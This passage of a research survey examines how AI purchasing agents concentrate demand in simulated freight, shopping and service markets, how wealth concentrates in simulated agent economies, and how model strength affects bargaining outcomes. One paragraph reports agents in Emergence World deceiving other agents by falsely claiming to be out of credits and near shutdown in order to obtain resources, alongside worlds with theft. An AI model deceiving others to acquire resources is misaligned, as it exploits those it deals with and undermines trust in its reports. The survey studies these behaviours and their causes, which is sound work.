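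Their main measure is the three largest carriers' share of a running count of agents' first choices. Each time an agent ranks a carrier first, that carrier's count goes up by one, and every night all the counts shrink by 5%, so a choice made two weeks ago counts about half as much as one made today. On the first day, the measure is the three leaders' share of that day's first choices. The settled value is the measure's average over days 26 to 30.

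With GPT agents and all twenty carriers on every list, the top three drew an average of 79% of first choices on day one across five runs, with single runs ranging from 62% to 96%. Because there were only fifty choices that day, the top three would have drawn about 30% even if shippers had chosen at random. The index then fell for about a week and settled at 0.42, compared with 0.18 for random choice.

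### How full trucks spread the orders out

On day one the agents have no history to copy, so their agreement must come from the agents themselves. For any given set of carriers, agents on all three models most often ranked the same carrier first. In one market it was the cheapest of the highly reliable carriers, and between 19 and 38 of the fifty agents chose it, depending on the model and on how the platform displayed reliability. This is algorithmic monoculture in a market that can react to it. People in the same position might try to avoid the carrier they expect others to choose. Ezaki and colleagues cite an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded different ones, while human players chose differently from one another.

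A popular carrier soon runs out of trucks. The largest carriers can move 70 tons a day and the average load is 16 tons, so a favourite with 37 requests can take four or five and must refuse the rest. The refused loads pass to the agents' second and third choices. Overnight, every carrier adjusts its price by a fixed rule:

new price = old price × [1 + 0.10 × (tons requested / daily capacity − 1)]

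The tons requested include loads the carrier turned away. For a 70-ton carrier, 37 average loads total 592 tons, which raises the price by about 75% in one night, subject to a ceiling.

In one run, the carrier that was most popular on the first day reached the price ceiling by day 13, and its share of shippers' first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Shippers who cared about price moved to cheap carriers with few or no reviews. One of these carriers had a true reliability of 0.90 but a displayed rating of 0.25, based on four early reviews. It carried 81 loads during the month, and its rating rose to 0.84. Economists have found that newcomers to human markets often can't get a first customer because they have no record. In this market, newcomers got their first customers when full carriers turned shippers away.

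To test whether price changes or capacity limits were spreading shippers' choices beyond the favourite, the researchers slowed the price rule from 10% to 5% and then to 2%, with only three runs at each slower speed. On day 2, the favourite kept 30% of first choices under the 5% rule and 41% under the 2% rule, compared with 23% under the original. By day 30, its share was between 15% and 17% under all three rules. The researchers' price changes therefore affected how quickly the choices spread, but capacity limits caused the spread itself. The correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 on the study's scale and halved the shippers' surplus, which is what a delivery is worth to them minus what they pay.

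The capacity limit also means that the index describes what shippers wanted, not what carriers earned. Three carriers with 70 tons each can move at most 210 of the roughly 800 tons shipped on an average day, or 26%, however many agents prefer them, so actual deliveries could never become very concentrated in a few firms.

The single figure of 0.42 also does not show that different kinds of shipper sometimes chose different carriers. In one run, shippers who put cost first ended the month paying 0.50 on average and spread themselves over the cheap carriers, while shippers who put reliability first paid 1.48 for the most reliable ones. Each kind of shipper ended up with a few favourites. In another run under the same rules, a single carrier took 58 to 68% of the first choices in three of the five groups, and four carriers got none.

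### Longer lists and different models

The platform decides how many carriers each agent sees. When GPT agents saw lists of three, five or ten carriers drawn at random, the index settled between 0.26 and 0.31. It settled at 0.40 with fifteen carriers and slightly higher with all twenty. With Gemini agents, the index followed the same pattern and reached 0.51.

Most of this happens because longer lists are more likely to include the favourite. If each list holds three of the twenty carriers, the favourite appears on only 15% of lists, and the other agents cannot choose it even if they prefer it. If each list holds all twenty, every agent sees it. Agents who saw the favourite chose it less often as the lists grew, 57% of the time from lists of three and 14% from lists of twenty.

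Ezaki and colleagues checked this by replaying the agents' day-one preferences with new random lists, without letting prices or capacity react. The index rose from 0.44 with three carriers to 0.73 with ten and 0.80 with twenty. They conclude that overlapping lists account for the shape of the rise. The match is loose, though, because the index rose mostly between three and ten carriers in the replay, but between ten and fifteen in the live market. Prices and full trucks seem to have offset the overlap only up to a point. It is unclear whether that point is ten carriers or half of all carriers, and the difference would matter greatly on a platform that lists hundreds.

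Claude agents stayed between 0.25 and 0.31, however long the list. Their lists came from the same random process as the other agents' lists, so the display cannot explain the difference. Unusual initial preferences don't explain it either, because Claude agents had the same favourite carrier on the first day as the others in the market where the researchers compared the models. The difference probably comes from how they respond afterwards. They may abandon a carrier sooner when it becomes expensive or refuses a load. The researchers did not identify a cause, so this is a guess, but they released every prompt and response, so someone could check it.

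### Simple rules as a test

The runs without language models test whether simpler behaviour would produce the same result. In one version, shippers choose at random, which gives the floor of 0.18. In another, they favour carriers in proportion to past business (preferential attachment, as in the mathematical models). In a third, past business first attracts shippers and later puts them off. Both popularity rules gave results close to the random floor. Copying is therefore a poor explanation of what the AI agents did, and in the default runs they had no popularity figures to copy.

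The fourth rule gives every carrier one score:

score = −0.8 × price + 1.1 × rating + 0.8 × capacity + 1.0 × specialty

All fifty formula-based shippers use the same weights and always rank the three carriers with the highest scores. This complete monoculture concentrates demand even when the lists are short. With all twenty carriers on display, only 23% of loads moved, about what three carriers can handle. The AI shippers got around 90% of their loads delivered. Their choices were much less alike than those of the formula-based shippers, though far more alike than chance would produce.

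The AI agents had five different priorities and the formula had one, so part of the gap between their results may come from the instructions rather than the models. A formula with five sets of weights, one for each priority, would settle this, but none was tested. If it also ended near 0.42, any sensible shopper with the same information would produce that concentration, and the language model would add little. The contrast between Claude and Gemini suggests that the model does matter, but it doesn't show how much.

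### Four remedies

The researchers then tried four changes to the default market, one at a time, with five runs each.

| Change | Settled index | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
| None (ten runs) | 0.46 | |
| Show each carrier's remaining capacity | 0.29 | Yes |
| Split the shippers among GPT, Claude and Gemini | 0.41 | No |
| Keep the list in a fixed order | about 0.42 | No |
| Show each carrier's recent popularity | about 0.44 | No |

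The first row is 0.46 instead of 0.42 because it includes five further runs of the same market, which shows how much an average over five runs can move. Even so, capacity disclosure stands out, because all five runs with it ended lower than any of the ten without it. With disclosure, the HHI over carriers on day one was 0.11 instead of 0.31, an effective number of about nine carriers instead of three (random choice would give about fourteen). Shippers' surplus more than doubled, from 0.19 to 0.41. Some of this gain came from delivering loads that would otherwise have been stranded, so not all of it came at carriers' expense.

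The figure for remaining capacity changes during the day. An agent that chooses late can therefore see that earlier shippers have used up most of the favourite seller's capacity, which it could not otherwise know. Disclosing remaining capacity gives agents a reason to act differently from one another without changing their preferences.

The result for mixed vendors matters more for measurement. Splitting the shippers almost evenly among three models cut the HHI over models from 1 to about 0.33, yet the carriers' index barely moved, because the three models tend to choose the same carrier. An indicator that counts models without testing how often they agree would have shown an improvement that hardly affected the carriers. Belgaid's correction for correlated errors addresses the same problem in farms. But five runs are too few to rule out a modest benefit from mixing vendors, and every mixed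 run ended with a carriers' index below the average for runs without a remedy.

Better information about quality did not clearly reduce concentration either. Over ten runs each, concentration averaged 0.46 with live customer ratings, 0.43 with ratings frozen at the start and 0.46 with each carrier's true reliability. Single runs ranged from 0.31 to 0.69, and the researchers warn that with ten runs they could have missed a difference of up to about 0.1. Reliability has no effect on deliveries in this market, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring it.

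Some of the wide range may be due to luck. Each run draws new carriers and loads, so two runs can end differently because the carriers differ or because of chance events during the run. The three rating conditions used the same ten sets of carriers, so the variation can be roughly divided. About 76% came from which set was drawn, and the remaining 24% from the rating condition and chance together. Measuring chance properly would require running a single fixed market many times, which Ezaki and colleagues leave for later work.

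### When the favourite depends on the model

The three freight models agreed on a favourite, but shopping agents often disagree. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES and tested agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent saw eight products based on real Amazon listings, arranged in two rows of four, and had to buy one for a user who had stated no preferences. The researchers shuffled the products' positions between trials.

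The agents never chose some sellers' products, such as the Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers. Claude bought one Fitbit fitness watch in 45% of trials, and the other two models each bought it in about 25%. If shoppers divided themselves evenly among the three models, the Fitbit would have about 32% of sales. If they all moved to Claude, it would have 45%, with no change to the watch or its price. When most shoppers use the same model, sales can therefore become concentrated among fewer sellers, and which sellers benefit depends on the model.

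Updating a model can have the same effect as switching to a different one. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares in the mock shop shifted substantially, and the model switched from favouring the bottom row of the page to the top row. This is direct evidence for the worry in the fifty-firm story, where one developer's update moved orders at half the firms.

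Freight carriers differ on a few numbers, and one of them is often clearly the best buy. Watches and staplers also differ in brand, appearance and wording, so models have more to disagree about. This probably explains why the vendors' models agreed in one experiment and not in the other, though nobody has tested both kinds of product in the same market.

Sellers and platforms can exploit these preferences. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI agent one product's description to rewrite, along with competitors' sales figures, and told it not to invent features. In three quarters of cases the rewrite had no measurable effect, but in the rest the product was chosen much more often, with a gain of 23.6 percentage points for one phone cover, the largest increase. A badge from the platform had a larger effect, which gives whoever awards it a good deal of influence over AI shoppers. When the page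 labelled a product "Overall Pick", its chance of selection rose from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini.

ACES has no human shoppers for comparison. It can show that the agents concentrate on a few products and differ from one another, but not that they concentrate more than people would.

### First on the page and first to answer

Some of the agents' preferences depend on a product's position rather than on the product itself. In ACES, a product that Claude bought 4.5% of the time when it appeared in the bottom right corner would sell about five times as often in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column instead. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

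*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a more recent audit of AI shoppers, found a milder position bias. The agent chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the other cues were weak. When it worked from images, however, it almost always chose by position.

When a seller's proposal arrives can matter much more than where the seller appears in the search results. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, put AI agents on both sides of a market. A customer's agent searches for restaurants or building contractors, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays for one. The models tested included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. Agents accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third, which gave the fastest seller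 a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The preference for the first proposal was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, accepting the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The order of the search results hardly affected the stronger models.

A preference for the first offer does not concentrate trade by itself. If three equal sellers take turns at being fastest, each ends up with about a third of the customers. But if one is always a second faster, perhaps because it pays for better computing, it could win nearly all the customers with an ordinary product. Bansal and colleagues note that sellers in such a market gain more from speed than from quality. Their simulated sellers couldn't act on this because no agent learned or invested between rounds. A platform might remove the advantage of speed by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together in random order.

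Customers' welfare fell here too when the number of search results rose from three to a hundred. It fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the extra businesses. In the freight market, shippers' surplus also fell as lists grew, for all three vendors, but the cause there was that everyone saw the same favourite.

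### Comparison with human buyers

Two experiments can show whether AI agents concentrate trade more than people do. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) reran a laboratory market in which sellers know more than buyers, as a mechanic knows more than a driver about the car's faults. Four sellers set prices, and four buyers each choose a seller or stay out. The seller learns whether the buyer's problem is large or small, and can cheat by giving a cheap treatment that doesn't work or by charging for an expensive one that the buyer never got. GPT-5.1 played every role for 16 rounds, in 15 separate markets per condition. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published results for human players in 2011.

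The table shows the version in which buyers cannot recognise sellers from one round to the next and cannot check which treatment they received.

| Players | Buyers per active seller | Price paid | Seller's profit per round | Buyer's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.54 | 5.35 | 2.36 | 1.21 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 3.03 | 4.66 | 2.04 | 1.61 |
| GPT-5.1, self-interested sellers | 3.19 | 3.95 | 1.31 | 2.50 |
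| GPT-5.1, sellers who maximise joint payoff | 3.48 | 3.43 | −0.82 | 6.23 |

If buyers took part as often as the human players did but chose sellers at random, each active seller would have about 1.3 buyers. Human buyers were slightly more concentrated than that. The AI buyers chose almost entirely by price, so nearly all of them went to the cheapest seller in each round. This happened in all 16 conditions, with between 2.5 and 4.0 buyers per active seller.

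The winning seller gained little power from this. Prices were lower than in the human markets, and in the last row the sellers lost money while serving almost everyone. (Profits are not fully comparable, because human sellers had a fallback payment that the AI sellers lacked.) The measure is also calculated separately for each round, and a different seller could take nearly every buyer each time, so the figures do not show that any seller built a lasting lead. Despite the low prices, most sellers without instructions to care about the buyer cheated whenever they could.

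The second comparison deals with lasting leads. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the MusicLab experiment on music charts with 168,480 agents on 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent looked at 48 unfamiliar song titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. In some simulated worlds it also saw how many recommendations each song already had. For every model, the researchers ran eight worlds that showed these counts and eight that also sorted the songs by them. Every world began with the same 48 songs and no recommendations, so if different songs won in different worlds, the songs themselves could not be the reason. The freight study did not repeat a fixed market in this way.

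Each model's choices were almost the same every time when its agents could not see the counts, but the worlds diverged for all 13 models when they could. When the songs were sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later results better than the songs' own appeal did for every model. Early luck can therefore decide which song wins when AI agents see one another's choices. Human charts drifted back towards the songs' own appeal in 15 of 16 worlds, but the AI charts showed no consistent return.

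Models without built-in reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people, while reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable. Three of the reasoning models fell slightly below the human level when the list was sorted. More capable models generally herded less. Sorted lists increased inequality among songs for all 13 models, but for the reasoning models the increase was smaller than it had been among people. Hashemi and colleagues caution that their agents read lyrics while the human participants listened to music, so the difference in task may explain part of the gap. This evidence suggests that newer models may be no more prone to herding than people in simple choices like these.

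In the freight market, by contrast, displaying popularity made no clear difference. Unlike a song, a popular carrier sells out and becomes more expensive, and its price and rating give the agent more information than its popularity does. Popularity feedback is therefore likely to matter most for goods that can be copied without limit, such as software and media.

There is still little evidence on whether AI demand is more uniform than human demand. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) review the early studies and find that most suggest it is. They also list factors that could restore variety, including different underlying models, more randomness in the models' answers, and agents that know their users' incomes and tastes.

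### From invented markets to real ones

Unlike records from real markets, these experiments can be controlled and repeated. The freight researchers could change the length of a list or the vendor while keeping the market's rules the same, and anyone with access to the models can rerun the experiment. But the freight carriers set prices by formula, never enter or leave the market, and don't try to win over the AI agents. Ezaki and colleagues expect that carriers who learned which carriers the models favor would make the concentration worse.

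In the freight market, a formula reliably raised prices when a carrier was full. If AI agents ran the selling side as well, this price correction might also work less smoothly. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a double auction, where buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when the two meet. Human traders in this kind of market usually find the price that balances supply and demand quickly. The AI traders took longer or never found it, and their behaviour varied between model families.

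All fifty freight agents also worked from the same prompt template. Real firms would write their own instructions, connect their own tools and have existing contracts, so Ezaki and colleagues regard the day-one agreement as an upper bound. The mixture of vendors tested only one source of variety, and nobody has yet tested fifty agents built by fifty different teams.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) comes a little closer to real markets. It compares models' choices among sellers offering the same product on Amazon with those of the BuyBox, the algorithm Amazon uses to pick a default seller. The comparison is useful because human shoppers on large platforms already face a shared algorithm. An AI agent that replaces the BuyBox might spread sales more widely or less widely than the platform does now.

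In the main experiments, AI agents make every purchase. Real industries will delegate gradually, and the arithmetic for the fifty firms suggests that the number of independent decision-makers falls fastest at the start. Researchers could test this with a freight market in which AI agents choose for 20 or 40% of shippers and people choose for the rest. They could adapt the Magentic software to mix people and agents.

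The experiments also fix two of the three quantities that matter. The researchers decide how many models the shippers use and have the shippers delegate everything, then measure what happens to the sellers. Any concentration occurs among carriers, watches or repair shops, and the AI systems themselves gain no customers, money or computing power. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) instead simulates a market in which AI agents are the products, users return to the ones that served them well, and each agent's share of the traffic changes over time. A framework of this kind could show how one model comes to have most of the users, which the freight study assumes from the start.

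## Simulated economies in which AI agents earn and keep wealth

In the market experiments, AI agents spent other people's money and kept nothing for themselves. Other researchers have given language-model agents their own accounts and let them earn, trade and save. These agents usually end up with unequal wealth. Inequality alone is unsurprising, since the traders in the mathematical models became unequal by tossing coins. It could come from how the agents behave, from unequal starting positions, or from rules that favour whoever is ahead.

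Five studies have designs that help tell these apart. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) ran small betting markets among copies of Claude Opus 4.8 and published predictions before the runs. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a tourist town in Nepal. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents at a time in a virtual town where they could vote, steal and die. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) opened an artificial society to the public as an online game. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) used a market to train teams of agents.

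| Study | Agents | Length | Measure of inequality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian | 3 per market | 40 rounds | Share of all wealth | At least 99.9% for the best-informed agent |
| Regmi and colleagues | 100 | 2 to 26 simulated weeks | Gini coefficient | 0.67 after 2 weeks, 0.64 after 26 |
| Akkil and colleagues | 10 per world | 15 days | Gini coefficient among survivors | 0.48 to 0.59 |
| Fan and colleagues | Tens of thousands | One snapshot | Median wealth by education and job | Rises with education |
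| Qi and colleagues | A changing population | 30 training tasks in one test | Each agent's wealth over time | Gathers on the most useful agents |

None of the five studies measured wealth in the same economy with the language models replaced by agents that act at random or follow a fixed rule. Their results therefore cannot show directly how much the language models contributed, though a simple calculation sometimes supplies the missing comparison.

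### Unequal from the start

Regmi and colleagues based their simulated town on a map of the Lakeside district of Pokhara, with 762 businesses. The agents work shifts and buy food, and some own a business and can set its prices and wages. Money enters or leaves only through a tourist account and a government account, so the researchers could trace every rupee.

After two simulated weeks, the Gini coefficient was 0.67, and the richest tenth of agents held 58% of the money. But the correlation between agents' starting and final wealth ranks was 0.96, and only 21% of agents had moved to a different fifth of the distribution, compared with 80% under a random reshuffle. If the agents had done nothing, the correlation would have been 1 and the Gini coefficient would have stayed at its starting value. Most of the inequality after two weeks was therefore present at the start.

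In longer runs, the correlation fell to 0.83 after twelve weeks and 0.75 after twenty-six. Wealth also became slightly more equal without intervention, with the Gini coefficient drifting down to 0.64. Only four runs lasted twelve weeks and only one lasted twenty-six, but every twelve-week run had more movement than every two-week run.

The agents' wealth changed slowly because they seldom spent. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees to each of twenty randomly chosen agents, and thirteen days later 96.7% of the money was still in their accounts. Human households typically spend between a fifth and a half of a windfall.

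Business owners hardly reacted to demand either. When twelve times as many tourists arrived, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, but total wages rose by only 3%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners changed fewer than one in three hundred menu prices. However, Regmi and colleagues note that the town's design makes prices sticky and that they never tried reminding owners they could raise pay.

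The Gini coefficient reflected none of this. It covers the money in agents' own wallets and bank accounts, so like any index of inequality among agents, it leaves out money that collects in firms. It stayed at 0.67 whether tourists were few or many, even though businesses held 50% more wealth in the busy town than in the quiet one.

### Rules that pick the winner

The rules of Qian's market almost entirely explain how wealth became concentrated in it. Each round has eight equally likely outcomes, and every agent divides its wealth among them as bets. All the bets go into one pool, and the agents that bet on the true outcome share it in proportion to those bets. Three agents received a clue about the outcome from a sensor. One sensor was perfect, one was wrong 10% of the time, and one was wrong 25% of the time. After forty rounds, the agent with the perfect sensor had at least 99.9% of the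 wealth in all five runs.

Each round multiplies an agent's wealth by

(fraction of its wealth on the true outcome) / (fraction of the whole pool on the true outcome)

The denominator is the same for everyone, so it cancels when we compare two agents. Suppose one agent has a perfect sensor, the other has a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, and each bets according to what it knows. The first agent's wealth relative to the second's grows by a factor of 1/0.9 when the second agent's sensor is right and 1/0.1 when it is wrong, which compounds to an average of about 38% a round. At that rate, an agent that started with equal wealth would hold a 99.9% share after a little over twenty rounds and be more than 400,000 times richer than its rival after forty. Any program that applied the rules of probability to the perfect sensor's readings would become just as rich.

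Qian's experiment shows that Claude's agents come close to that spreadsheet. In theory, the difference between two agents' growth rates equals the difference in how much they know. Qian set a tolerance of 0.05 in advance, on a scale where complete knowledge counts as 2.08, and the largest error was 0.046. This part of the test used the beliefs agents stated when asked. The whole project cost $138.76, so other researchers could cheaply repeat it with different models.

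One prediction, that two agents with identical information would finish equally rich, failed in two of the four runs that Qian could score, where their final wealth was far apart. The agents tended to bet everything on one outcome, so if one of the pair happened to choose a losing outcome, it lost all its wealth and could never recover. Identical traders also become unequal by luck in the yard-sale model, but there nobody can lose everything in a single trade. Smaller bets or a minimum level of wealth would remove the problem.

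*Economy of Minds* is designed to select agents by wealth. At each step of a task, an agent enters an auction if it judges that it can help. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and collects any reward. All agents pay rent. Qi and colleagues delete agents that go bankrupt and create new ones by varying the instructions of the rich ones, so an agent's wealth determines how much of the next generation resembles it.

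Copying rich agents improved performance. Average accuracy on a set of financial research questions was 52.5% with the full system and 33.5% without the copying. The copying also did not produce a single dominant agent. When the researchers added a generalist with access to every tool, its lineage briefly grew and then shrank back to one agent, while some types of specialist grew to between five and eight agents. But every agent ran on the same underlying model, so the HHI over models would be 1 throughout, even though a count of agents would show a varied economy.

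*AIvilization* resembles a society with expensive schools and housing, in that an agent needs both a high education score and good housing to get the best jobs. Better housing also lets an agent send more job applications. The platform can raise the score required for a job so that only the top 28% of agents, for example, qualify, however much everyone studies. Chief executives, principals and hospital directors end up richest. Fan and colleagues say that this stratification follows from the rules, and that only the way agents sort themselves into the ranks is emergent.

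Human players may also have influenced which agents rose. Agents in high-status jobs had often received early instructions to study before working. Fan and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, since those agents may have had other advantages. If the instructions did help, some of the inequality among agents comes from differences in how well their players plan.

### What the agents' behaviour adds

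*Emergence World* comes closest to isolating the effect of behaviour, because all the agents start with the same resources and the five worlds differ only in the models that run them. Agents hold computing credits, which they can give away, steal or spend. In the Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini worlds, all ten agents died. The Gini coefficient was 0.48 in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 world and 0.51 in the Gemini 3 Flash world, where everyone survived. A mixed world with all four models had three survivors and a coefficient of 0.59.

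Chance alone can produce figures like these. When agents meet in random pairs and exchange money at random, wealth settles into an exponential distribution, according to *Exploring the impact of multi-agent wealth exchange model on inequality reduction* (2025). For ten agents, this distribution gives an average Gini coefficient of 0.45, and about two thirds of outcomes fall between 0.36 and 0.54. The Claude and Gemini worlds both fall in that range. Differences in luck or skill at investing can increase inequality further. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which uses no language models, the coefficient rose from 0.44 to 0.75 as returns on wealth became more uneven.

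The mixed world's coefficient of 0.59 also leaves out the seven agents that died. With only three holders, the standard formula cannot give more than 0.67, so 0.59 is close to the maximum. Counting the dead agents as holding nothing raises the coefficient to 0.88. Akkil and colleagues warn that with so few agents, a change in one agent's wealth can shift the result, and they report one representative run per world. Even 22 participants leave wide uncertainty. For a live competition among AI agents, *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (2026) gives a Gini coefficient of 0.58 for scores, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.72.

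Some agents in *Emergence World* got credits from others by claiming that they had none left and would shut down unless someone sent them one, when the ledger showed that they had credits to spare. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in the Claude world, which otherwise had no thefts or violence. Because these agents deceived one another to gain resources, the Claude world is not a clean example of inequality without power-seeking.

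The Nepalese town provides better evidence that the model matters. Regmi and colleagues switched every agent from Qwen3.8-27B to gpt-oss-20b and changed nothing else. The Gini coefficient rose by 5.8%, to about 0.71, and median wealth fell by 23%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect. However, gpt-oss-20b failed more than twice as often when using economic tools, such as those for buying food or starting a shift, and these failures may explain some of the difference.

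The way a simulation displays wealth can change the result. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) divided agents into rich, middle and poor groups and printed each agent's wealth beside its name. Over ten rounds of giving, the poor group gained more than the rich group on 11 of the 15 models tested. Poor agents strongly favoured their own group, while rich agents kept more for themselves. Showing the figures also changed how the agents shared, so a simulation that shows them may overstate or understate the inequality that would arise without them.

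### When a stronger model does the bargaining

Differences between agents matter more directly to people when the agents bargain for them. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines its title term as the gaps in power and outcomes that could follow if some people have more or better agents than others. The best test so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which used real belongings and real money.

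Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each, and Claude interviewed them briefly about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, differences between people cannot explain the gap in results between the models.

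Opus closed about two more deals per person than Haiku. For the same item, it got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each advantage was about an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

The people with weaker agents did not notice. On a seven-point scale of fairness, where 4 is even, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. User complaints would therefore be a poor way to detect the gap, but randomly assigning models and comparing prices would reveal it.

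The employees carried out only the 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, that agents made in one of the all-Opus markets. Haiku bargained only in the two mixed markets, so every comparison between the models relies partly on deals over real possessions that were never carried out. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered and had little incentive to exploit one another.

In simulated negotiations, an agent's share of the gains may depend partly on how quickly it concedes. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly as a buyer and kept 24% of the gains from trade. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly as a seller and kept 73%, though it closed fewer sales than the other leading models. The other side's messages also affect the outcome. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 struck slightly better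 deals when the researchers removed their opponents' messages and left only the offers.

A stronger model does not always take a larger share in bargaining. In the supply-chain bargaining in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the split depended on which company had made the model, and GPT-5.2 agreed to "fairer" deals that left more for the seller. Some models may have learned to be generous in training, in which case bargaining results reflect their generosity as well as their ability.

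A gap in individual deals leads to lasting concentration only if the winners can use their gains to win again, for example by paying for a better agent. Nobody in Project Deal could do that. The gap also gives everyone a reason to switch to the strongest model. If everyone switched, the differences between people would mostly disappear, but one developer would have every customer and the HHI over models would reach 1.

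*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists two proposed remedies: a basic agent for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. A basic agent for everyone would narrow the gap, but it could also increase dependence on whichever model the service uses. The paper also notes that agents could help people against online platforms, which already have great power over their users.

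### People in these economies

None of the five wealth studies includes people who hold money alongside the agents. Human players steer the agents in *AIvilization*, but only the agents have accounts. The tourists in the Nepalese town are a stream of simulated spending. These studies can therefore show wealth moving between agents but not from people to agents.

Wealth inequality among agents and the agents' share of all wealth can change independently. Suppose ten agents hold a tenth of all wealth, divided equally, and people hold the rest. One agent could take everything from the other nine without changing the people's share. Or the agents' combined share could grow to half while remaining equally divided, which would leave the Gini coefficient among them at zero.

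Project Deal does include people with money, but its agents worked for those people, who kept the proceeds. In one small exception, an employee told Claude it could buy itself a present for less than $5, and it chose nineteen ping-pong balls, which Anthropic keeps in the office on its behalf.

Measuring a shift of wealth from people to agents would require an economy in which both have accounts and compete for the same work. Researchers could adapt the Nepalese town by letting people take over half of the residents and recording the agents' combined share each week. They would also need a version in which simple rules replaced the language models, because a program that doesn't need sleep or food might accumulate money however it makes decisions. Outside a simulation, an agent's earnings normally belong to the person or firm that runs it, so a rising agent share would be recorded as the owner's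 wealth.

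## Financial markets: a long record of automated trading

For decades, trading firms have used programs that buy and sell without human approval, and the firms' owners keep the profits. These programs leave better records than most automated agents do. An exchange's computers log every order, the firm that sent it and the moment it arrived, and a regulator can demand the log. When a company's AI agent buys packaging, only the company and its software vendor have comparable records.

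The most detailed records concern high-frequency trading, in which a firm's computers send and cancel orders within fractions of a second, usually to earn very small amounts very often. Outsiders see much less of it than regulators do. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026) reports that public data do not identify it. In a private sample of 120 Nasdaq stocks from 2009, high-frequency firms accepted a standing offer in an average of 33% of a stock's daily volume and had posted the offer in an average of 25%. The researchers trained a model on that sample and used it to estimate both shares for 8,314 American stocks from 2010 to 2023. The estimates treat high-frequency traders as one group, so they cannot be used to calculate how concentrated trading is among firms.

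### Races that last millionths of a second

Suppose a firm is offering to sell a share in London for £10.00 when a price jump in Chicago makes the share worth £10.02. Other firms rush to buy at £10.00, and the seller rushes to cancel. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so only the firm whose message arrives first gets the two pence. Economists call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a message arrives.

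Ordinary market data do not show which firms lost a race to trade, because an order that arrives too late changes nothing on the exchange's list of offers. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the exchange's own message log, which includes failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. Britain's financial regulator has the legal power to request such logs. The study covers about 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange, involving the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. It counts a race when some firms succeed and others fail to reach the same offer at almost the same moment.

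The average stock among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these stocks, or 44% under the researchers' broadest definition of a race.

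A typical race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money when measured one second later. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating from a single exchange, that such races are worth around $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets.

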